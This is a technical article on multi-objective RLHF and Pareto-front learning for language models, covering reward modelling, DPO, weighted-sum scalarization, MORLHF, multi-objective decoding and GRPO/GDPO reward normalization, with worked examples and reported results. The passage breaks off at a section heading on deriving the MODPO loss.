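# Multi-objective RLHF and Pareto-front learning for language models

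## What it means to train a language model on several objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training a language model on several human preferences at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgements into one score and trains the model to raise it. The multi-objective form keeps a separate score for each objective, which may be a quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness, or the approval of a particular group of people. A model can rarely do best on every objective, so researchers look for a range of models, or one adjustable model, that covers the worthwhile trade-offs. The Pareto front is the set of achievable score combinations in which no score can be raised without lowering another.

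### Training on one reward

RLHF starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which later work largely keeps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt, and the researchers used the resulting pairwise comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its replies scored higher.

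The usual way to get from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two replies have equal scores, the labeler has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and if one scores 1 higher, the chance of preferring it is about 73%. To fit the reward model, researchers minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the reply the labeler chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The labeler can also be a language model. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) reports that the field has shifted towards such judges, which are cheaper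 than humans but have their own biases, such as a bias towards long answers.

A reward model is reliable only on text like the text it has seen. If training chases its score without restraint, the language model drifts into replies that score well and read badly. The remedy in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was a charge for moving away from the starting model, and it has stayed. In the standard notation the language model is a policy $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over replies to a prompt, and the model before preference training is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then solves

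$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's replies. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference is penalized. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence for much of training, so doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence.

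Reinforcement learning is not the only way to this optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the policy that solves the problem above is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. The constant is too expensive to compute. But the formula also runs backwards and expresses the reward through the policy, as $r(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two replies to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a classification loss on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training:

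$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

### What one score hides

Both routes let whoever labels the comparisons decide what "better" means. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) argues for several objectives on the grounds that labelers may not share that meaning. Two labelers may agree about which of two replies is more helpful and which is more harmless, yet disagree about which is better overall because one cares more about help and the other more about harm.

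Suppose someone asks a chatbot how thieves steal cars. Reply A explains the methods in detail, reply B describes them in general terms and turns to prevention, and reply C is a refusal. Two labelers agree on how each reply scores on each quality, but the first puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness and the second puts 20%.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | First labeler (0.8, 0.2) | Second labeler (0.2, 0.8) | Average weights (0.5, 0.5) |
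|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The first labeler marks reply A as better than reply C, and the second marks the opposite. A dataset that records only these verdicts contains a contradiction, even though the labelers agree on every fact about the replies.

Zhong and colleagues also derived the objective that results from pooling the labels. If labeler $h$ supplies a share $p^h$ of the data and gives objective $i$ the weight $\lambda_i^h$, the pooled objective gives objective $i$ the average weight $\sum_h p^h\lambda_i^h$. With equal shares, this favours reply B, which neither labeler ranks first. The result holds only approximately in practice, because the proof adds up the labelers' objectives directly, whereas a Bradley-Terry model fitted to mixed labels averages their choice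 probabilities. B isn't obviously a failure, since two people who had to share one chatbot might well settle on it. The complaint is stronger when people don't have to share. Zhong and colleagues give the example of children, who need a very cautious assistant, and chemists, who know the hazards and want the information.

It is harder to tell how much real disagreement comes from differing weights. Zhong and colleagues point to the low agreement that Bai and colleagues reported, about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. But those crowdworkers judged helpfulness (with honesty) in one set of conversations and harmfulness in another, rather than giving one overall verdict, so much of that disagreement must have arisen within a dimension. Ouyang and colleagues did have contractors rank replies overall, and those contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.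 Splitting "better" into separate dimensions removes disagreement over how to weigh them, but people can still disagree about which reply is better on a single dimension.

The InstructGPT work also shows that when the pipeline has only one score, the researchers decide how to balance the objectives. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers cared most about those two. They therefore fixed the trade-off in the labeling instructions, before anyone had seen what the alternatives would look like.

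### Dominance and the Pareto front

The alternative is to keep the scores separate. Each of $m$ objectives has its own comparisons and its own reward model, and the models' scores form a reward vector $\mathbf{r}(x,y) = (r_1(x,y),\dots,r_m(x,y))$. A policy has a vector of average scores, $\mathbf{J}(\pi) = (J_1(\pi),\dots,J_m(\pi))$. A desired trade-off is expressed as a preference vector $\mathbf{w} = (w_1,\dots,w_m)$, whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. The pairs of weights in the table are preference vectors.

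Papers differ on where the KL penalty goes. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) subtracts it from every component of $\mathbf{J}$, while *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) defines the components by reward alone. For a weighted sum, subtracting the penalty from every component is equivalent to subtracting it once from the total, because the weights add up to one: $\sum_i w_i(\mathbb{E}[r_i] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}) = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$. The two conventions still give different Pareto fronts, since only the first includes the penalty in the components.

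With one reward, any two policies are comparable: one scores higher, or they tie. With a vector this breaks down, as Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain, because one policy may lead on the first objective and trail on the second. Only a partial order survives. Policy $\pi$ dominates policy $\pi'$ when

$$J_i(\pi) \ge J_i(\pi') \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad J_j(\pi) > J_j(\pi') \text{ for at least one } j.$$

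A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of score combinations that Pareto-optimal policies reach. For example, if three policies have average scores matching the three replies above, (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.9), none of them dominates another. The policy at (0.7, 0.7) would dominate a fourth at (0.6, 0.6) because it scores higher on both qualities, so someone who wants more of each has no reason to keep the fourth.

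Dominance is attractive because it needs no weights, but without weights it leaves many pairs of models unranked. For example, neither (0.9, 0.3) nor (0.7, 0.7) dominates the other. Even a model that refused every request could be Pareto optimal, provided no other model were both as harmless and more useful. A Pareto-optimal model is therefore not necessarily one that anyone would want, even though no other model improves on it in one objective without doing worse in another.

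Two objectives can also seem to conflict when a model could still improve on both, and so is not on the Pareto front. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other quality. But reward models trained on a mixture learned both, and larger ones improved on both at once and became less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. Some of the apparent trade-off therefore came from small models and one-sided data.

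To compare whole sets of policies, researchers most often use the hypervolume, which early papers called the "size of the space covered". Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it as the measure of a union of boxes. Each box stretches from a fixed reference point to one of the policies' scores. With the reference point at (0, 0), the three policies above give three overlapping rectangles. Between 0 and 0.3 on the first axis the tallest rectangle reaches 0.9, between 0.3 and 0.7 it reaches 0.7, and between 0.7 and 0.9 it reaches 0.3. The area covered is

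$$0.3\times 0.9 + 0.4\times 0.7 + 0.2\times 0.3 = 0.27 + 0.28 + 0.06 = 0.61.$$

Without the middle policy, the area falls to 0.45. Adding the dominated policy at (0.6, 0.6) doesn't change the area, because its rectangle lies inside one already counted. Hypervolume therefore increases when a set of policies extends further out or fills gaps, though its value depends on the reference point.

### Qualities and groups

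The same notation can describe two rather different situations. In the car-theft example, the objectives were qualities of a reply, and everyone agreed on the scores. In other work, the objectives are groups of people, and $r_i$ is the approval of group $i$. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats both as cases of one problem, listing language-model criteria such as helpfulness and honesty alongside federated learning, where many clients train a shared model and each client's performance is an objective. Dominance, the front and the hypervolume are defined the same way in both cases.

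The weights, however, mean something different here. A weight on harmlessness reflects a preference, which a user or a company can set for itself. A weight on a group determines how much that group's approval counts in a model it shares with others, so one user cannot settle it alone. This distinction also depends on people judging each quality alike and differing only in how they weigh the qualities, as Zhong and colleagues assume. If two communities disagree about what counts as harmful, harmlessness is no longer one objective, and a single reward model for it hides the conflict, as the overall score did.

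### From operations research to language models

Multi-objective optimization developed in operations research and was used in engineering design, finance and transport planning long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Multi-objective reinforcement learning extended it to sequences of decisions. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" challenges the need for multiple objectives, because it holds that maximizing a single cumulative reward can capture everything people mean by goals. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) examines when it is a bad idea to collapse objectives into one number in advance, without disputing that this can often be done.

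One of their cases is a transport system that must balance travel time against pollution when the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planning afresh each day may be infeasible, so it helps to compute in advance a set of policies that contains the best one for any price. In another case the weights never become explicit, because the users cannot say how much a spoiled view should count or because the decision belongs to a committee whose members want different things. People find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to put numbers on hypothetical ones. Hayes and colleagues added the political argument that an engineer who fixes the reward by trial and error is making a decision that belongs to someone else. A general-purpose chatbot closely resembles the committee case, because its millions of users want different things.

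Lee and colleagues trace how multi-objective training was extended to language models through linear scalarization, which combines the rewards into a weighted sum and uses that sum as the reward in ordinary RLHF. Related work, including *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), treats some objectives as constraints that the policy must satisfy, giving them priority over the rest.

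Researchers use several methods to train a model on a reward vector. The standard one, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), does a separate reinforcement learning run on the weighted sum of rewards for each preference vector. Other methods keep the weighted sum but reach its optimum, which has a known formula, with a DPO-style preference loss. Researchers who doubt that a weighted sum can find every acceptable trade-off prefer a nonlinear rule, such as minimizing the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Another approach adjusts the weights during training as the objectives improve at different speeds. Researchers concerned about neglected groups maximize the score of the worst-off group. Others train a single conditioned policy, which takes the preference vector as an input and changes its replies accordingly.

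## The case for a weighted sum of rewards

Linear scalarization trains the model on the weighted sum of its rewards:

$$R_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, r_i(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y).$$

A weighted sum of rewards is attractive mainly because it lets researchers keep the standard RLHF pipeline. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that most multi-objective pipelines use this approach.

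*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) defends linear rewards for reinforcement learning in general. Linear rewards are easy to interpret, since the weights show how much of one quality the designer would give up for another. The paper also repeats an argument from early work on inferring rewards from behaviour that linear rewards are usually enough, because designers can put any nonlinearity into the individual terms. A linear form also lets designers find the weights by asking a person which of two hypothetical outcomes they prefer. Each answer confines the weight vector to one side of a plane through the origin. If each question cuts the remaining region roughly in half, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision wanted. The method assumes reliable answers, since one mistake can permanently exclude the true weights.

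### What a weighted sum guarantees

The theoretical argument is that every optimum at strictly positive weights is Pareto optimal. Suppose $\pi^*$ maximizes $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{J}(\pi)$ with every $w_i > 0$, and suppose some policy $\pi'$ dominates it. Then

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{J}(\pi') - \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{J}(\pi^*) = \sum_i w_i\big(J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi^*)\big) > 0,$$

because no term is negative and at least one is positive. So $\pi^*$ was not the maximum after all, which is a contradiction.

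Lee and colleagues note that if a weight is zero, the optimum may be only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy improves every objective at once, but one may improve the objective with zero weight without worsening the others.

The guarantee also depends on whether $\mathbf{J}$ includes the KL penalty. If $\mathbf{J}$ has the penalty subtracted from every component, the proof applies unchanged. If $\mathbf{J}$ counts only reward, the trained policy maximizes $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{J} - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$, and the guarantee is only that no policy at least as close to the reference dominates the optimum. A policy farther from the reference might dominate it.

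Raising the weight on an objective also never lowers that objective's score at an exact optimum. If the weight on harmlessness rises while the others stay fixed, a less harmless alternative gains less from the change than the old optimum does. The old optimum already scored at least as well under the old weights, so the alternative cannot overtake it.

None of this shows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights, and critics argue that this method can miss acceptable trade-offs.

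### The optimal policy

The optimal policy for a weighted sum has the same form as the single-reward optimum behind direct preference optimization, with $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}$ in place of $r$:

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)$ is again the normalizing constant. To see why, solve this formula for $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}$ and substitute the result into the training objective. For a single prompt, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathbf{w}})$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi_{\mathbf{w}}$. So $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the unique optimum.

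A new example has three possible replies, a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Reply | Rewards | Weighted sum at (0.5, 0.5) | Probability | Weighted sum at (0.9, 0.1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 10.7% | 0.9 | 88.1% |
| B | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 78.7% | 0.7 | 11.9% |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 10.7% | 0.1 | 0.03% |

At equal weights, B's weighted sum is 0.2 higher than A's, which makes B $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$ times as likely as A and gives it a probability of about 79%. At weights of (0.9, 0.1), A leads by the same margin and has a probability of about 88%. B's weighted sum is 0.7 whatever the weights are, so B remains the most likely until one weight exceeds 0.7. A larger penalty makes the probabilities more even, so with $\beta = 1$, B would have a probability of only 38% at equal weights.

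The example also shows why the KL qualification is needed. At equal weights, the optimal policy averages about 0.66 on each objective. A policy that always gave reply B would average 0.7 on both and dominate it on reward, but its divergence from the reference would be 1.10 instead of 0.43. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for the extra divergence is larger than the gain in reward.

### Mixing models that each serve one objective

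The formula has a useful consequence. Let $\pi_i$ be the optimum for objective $i$ alone, with the same reference policy and the same $\beta$, and let $Z_i(x)$ be its normalizing constant. Raise each of these policies to the power of its weight and multiply:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\sum_i w_i}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\prod_i Z_i(x)^{-w_i}.$$

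The weights sum to one, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ appears exactly once. The last product doesn't depend on the reply, so normalizing the right-hand side gives $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$. The optimum for any preference vector is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the single-objective optima.

In the example, the model trained only on the first objective gives A 95.3%, B 4.7% and C almost nothing. The model trained only on the second gives the same probabilities with A and C swapped. The geometric mean of the two models' probabilities is about 0.047 for B but only 0.006 for A and for C, because each of those is nearly impossible under one of the models. After normalization B has 79%, which matches the formula. An ordinary average of the two models would leave B at 4.7% and split nearly all the rest between A and C.

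*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this identity into a method called multi-objective decoding. The method uses one model trained for each objective. At each step of writing a reply, it raises every model's next-token probabilities to the power of that model's weight, multiplies them, and chooses the token with the highest product. This is the same as choosing the token with the highest weighted sum of the models' logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. A user can change the weights without retraining, but every model has to run at every step and all must share a tokenizer.

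The method is only an approximation, because the identity holds for whole replies. Choosing one token at a time ignores what comes later, so decoding can begin with tokens that are probable under both models and then reach a point where every continuation is improbable under one of them.

It still works well in practice. Shi and colleagues tested eleven preference vectors on summaries of Reddit posts, using models trained for quality and for faithfulness. Their front generally lay above those of MORLHF and of a method that averages the models' parameters. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, the total reward was 12.8% higher than with parameter averaging. MORLHF did better at balancing harmlessness against humour. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone aren't conclusive, since a model can gain reward by drifting from the reference model, and their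 decoding rule gives no direct way to measure that drift. They offer sample replies as evidence that the drift was small.

### Multi-objective RLHF, step by step

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave an early example of training a language model on a weighted sum of rewards. They asked annotators to mark errors in long answers to factual questions and sort them into three categories: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable claims; and missing information. They trained a reward model for each category. The relevance model scored each part of a sentence, the factuality model each sentence, and the completeness model the whole answer. They used the weighted sum of these scores, minus a KL penalty, as the reward for training the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard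 reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

The resulting model made fewer errors in every category than one trained on overall preferences. Changing the weights changed its behaviour, and an analysis showed that the reward models competed with one another. Annotators also agreed more about specific errors than about which of two answers was better overall.

Wu and colleagues also gave rewards more often, so separating the objectives accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate experiment where the only objective was avoiding toxic text, scoring each sentence instead of the whole output cut the toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081.

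The general procedure, MORLHF, runs as follows.

1. Prepare the reference policy and train one reward model per objective.
2. Choose a preference vector $\mathbf{w}$ and make a fresh copy of the reference policy.
3. Let the copy reply to a batch of prompts, score each reply with every reward model, compute $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}$ and subtract the KL penalty.
4. Update the copy by reinforcement learning so that replies with higher totals become more likely, and return to step 3 until training ends.
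5. Save the model, return to step 2 and choose the next preference vector.

The average scores of the saved models form what Zhou and colleagues call the empirical front, which approximates the true one. The reward models can be reused for every preference vector, but steps 2 to 4 need a full training run for each one, so the standard complaint against the method is that it takes too much compute. Zhou and colleagues add that reinforcement learning is already unstable and that conflicting objectives make it more so.

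Later papers often compare their methods with MORLHF. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, describe it as the theoretical upper bound for their own method, although it required so much compute that they ran it for only a few preference vectors. That description fits the exact optimum $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ better than an actual training run. On the Reddit summaries, the decoding method generally outperformed MORLHF while using less compute, which suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached the optimum.

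### Combining rewards, advantages or losses

MORLHF combines the objectives' rewards, but a trainer can also combine their advantages. Reinforcement learning algorithms compute advantages from rewards to measure how much better a reply did than expected. Lee and colleagues compute an advantage for each objective and pass the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i \hat{A}_i$ to PPO. Li and colleagues do the same, but a nonlinear rule recomputes the weights during training.

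With fixed weights and exact expectations, the trainer gets the same result from adding up rewards as from adding up advantages. This is because an advantage is a reward minus an expected reward, and the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. The results differ when the trainer also divides by something, such as a standard deviation.

Combining losses differs from combining rewards, even in theory. Zhou and colleagues describe a baseline, DPO loss weighting, that trains on two preference datasets at once by minimizing $(1-w)\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_1) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_2)$. Suppose reply A is 4 points ahead of reply C on the first objective and 1 point behind on the second, and both datasets contain this pair. At equal weights, the weighted sum of rewards puts A ahead by 1.5, so a labeler with that reward would choose A 82%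 of the time. Loss weighting instead fits the average of two choice probabilities, 98% and 27%. The average is 63%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.51. The logistic curve flattens at the ends, so strong preferences count for less than in the weighted sum of rewards. Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) avoids this problem by changing the loss so that its optimum is $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$.

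### Weights mean nothing without a scale

How strongly a weight of 0.5 prioritizes helpfulness depends on the units of the helpfulness reward. Suppose the first reward in the A/B/C example were multiplied by ten, as if its reward model reported scores out of ten. At weights of (0.5, 0.5), the optimal policy would then give reply A more than 99.99% of the probability and B almost none, although neither the weights nor anyone's opinion of the replies had changed. On the original scale, the same policy is optimal for weights of about (0.91, 0.09) with $\beta$ reduced from 0.1 to 0.018.

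Shi and Knox point out that doubling every weight leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, so only the direction of the weight vector matters. With a KL penalty, its length matters too, because doubling every weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Changing a reward's units can therefore alter both the balance between objectives and how far the policy moves from the reference. Adding a constant to a reward has no effect, because $Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)$ absorbs it.

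Learned reward models score replies on different scales. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between two scores depends on how consistently labelers prefer one reply to the other. If labelers nearly always agree about harmlessness but often disagree about humour, the harmlessness model will tend to produce wider gaps and have more influence at the same weight. Hand-written rewards have the same problem. In one tool-calling task, where a model learns to call outside software, the reward for correct formatting is 0 or 1 while the reward for a correct call runs from −3 to 3, so at equal weights correctness can change the total six times as much.

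### Normalization under GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, seems at first to solve the problem. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and computes each reply's advantage from the group's own statistics:

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

GRPO normalizes the total after adding the rewards together, so doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, but differences in scale between the rewards are not corrected. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn symbolic music into programs, warns that a reward with high variance can dominate the advantage even when the others have substantial weights. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the one with the largest scale accounts for 91.1% of the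 total's variance.

Normalizing the total reward also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of two replies and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The totals are (0, 1) in one group and (0, 2) in another. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, (−0.71, 0.71), so it reinforces the reply that earned both rewards no more strongly than the reply that earned only one.

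Liu and colleagues propose Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

$$\hat{A}_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,G})}.$$

Normalizing again over the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as the number of rewards increases. Before that step, the (0, 1) group still gets (−0.71, 0.71), but the (0, 2) group gets (−1.41, 1.41).

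They compared the methods on tool calling, where the second objective was correct formatting, and on mathematics, where it was a 4,000-token limit on answers. The mathematics rows below are for AIME, a hard competition exam.

| Task and model | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with GDPO | Second objective, GRPO → GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% | Correct format: 76.3% → 80.7% |
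| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% | Correct format: 81.6% → 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | Too long: 10.8% → 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | Too long: 2.1% → 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3 4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | Too long: 2.5% → 0.1% |

Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. On AIME, the length limit lowered every model's accuracy under both methods. In coding with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed on four benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward, for bug-free code, the two methods' pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

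Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as some GRPO variants do, would also distinguish (0, 1) from (0, 2). But when Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, the model never learned the format and scored 0% on it.

The independent evidence is weaker. Hu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on coding at four model sizes. The average scores differed by at most 0.2 percentage points at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest, 7B. Their own method, CorrGRPO, keeps the plain weighted sum and changes only the divisor. It computes the divisor from the correlations between rewards instead of their covariances, so that no reward dominates the divisor through scale alone. CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

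The theoretical case for GDPO is also less clear than the (0, 1) and (0, 2) example suggests. With two replies, GRPO discards the size of the gap even when there is only one reward, so this problem isn't specific to multiple objectives. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO can't distinguish between replies whose reward vectors have the same weighted total, but a weighted sum is supposed to treat those replies as equally good. Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO, unlike GRPO, would produce nonzero advantages when three replies earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. At equal weights, GDPO's advantages would also be zero, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

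GDPO in effect changes the weights. Dividing reward $i$ by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ is the same as replacing $w_i$ with $w_i/\sigma_i$, and $\sigma_i$ differs from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is 0.25 if one of 16 replies earns it and 0.52 if eight do, so the rarer success counts about twice as much. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly calls GDPO a form of implicit reward weighting that still lets conflicting objectives interfere with each other. Under GDPO, a weight is the value of one standard deviation of a reward among the current model's replies to a prompt, so its meaning doesn't depend on the reward's units. But the standard deviation changes during training, and the effective weights change with it, so the two-line proof of Pareto optimality, which assumes fixed weights, no longer applies.

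### When a larger weight fails to help

Even when the rewards have comparable scales, changing a weight may not change the model much. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correct mathematics at 1 and lowered the weight on answer length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers from the 7B model changed by at most 1.3 percentage points and did not consistently rise. It rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to one goal being easier than the other, since the model learns to write short answers within about 100 training steps but takes much longer to improve at mathematics.

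In the A/B/C example, B has the highest weighted sum for every first weight between 0.3 and 0.7. A flat response like this isn't by itself a fault in the weighted sum, but it means users can't assume that a small change in the weights will produce a small change in behaviour.

Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the reward itself, giving credit for a short answer only if it was also correct. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight now steadily relaxed the length limit. The new reward is still a weighted sum, but its length term depends on both objectives. Shi and Knox suggest putting nonlinearity there, inside the terms of the sum.

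Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) found a more serious failure in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business procedures into flowchart-like diagrams. Automated metrics scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntactic quality (whether it follows the rules of the notation), pragmatic quality (whether it is simple enough to read) and semantic quality (whether it matches a reference diagram). Some runs weighted the three equally, and others gave one three times the weight of each of the others. The training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, also divided the total reward by its standard deviation within a group.

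The table shows the score on the emphasized quality for models that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on example diagrams.

| Emphasized quality | Llama, equal weights | Llama, emphasized | Qwen, equal weights | Qwen, emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Pragmatic | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Semantic | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

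Only one of the six attempts raised the score it targeted. Emphasizing pragmatic quality raised Qwen's pragmatic score, but its syntactic score fell from 0.888 to 0.812. These scores are also averages over valid diagrams only, and emphasizing semantic quality reduced the number of valid diagrams Llama produced from 102 to 38 out of 105.

Extra weight on syntax could not have produced a drop like Llama's if training had found the exact optimum. Under the syntax-heavy weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the model trained with equal weights scores 0.861, while the model trained with the syntax-heavy weights scores 0.684. Training therefore failed to find a much better policy for the syntax-heavy reward. Rombach and colleagues suggest that when one quality dominates the reward and the sampled diagrams hardly differ on it, the ranking within each group is mostly noise. They recommend equal weights as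 the default.

Rombach and colleagues' own results are a reason to be cautious about that advice. For models that skipped supervised fine-tuning, the emphasized quality scored higher than in the main equal-weight run in five of six cases. They also trained every model with a second implementation of the same equal-weight reward, and for Llama without fine-tuning the two versions scored 0.664 and 0.839 on syntax. Compared with this second version, emphasis helped in only three of the six cases. Two runs on the same reward can differ by 0.175, so one run per setting is too few to show how much of the effect comes from the weights.

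## Optimizing the weighted sum without reinforcement learning

The best policy for a weighted sum of rewards has a known formula, so researchers can also find it without MORLHF's reinforcement learning runs. Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends direct preference optimization (DPO) from one reward to several. It trains on preference data for one objective and uses reward models for the others.

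### Deriving the loss

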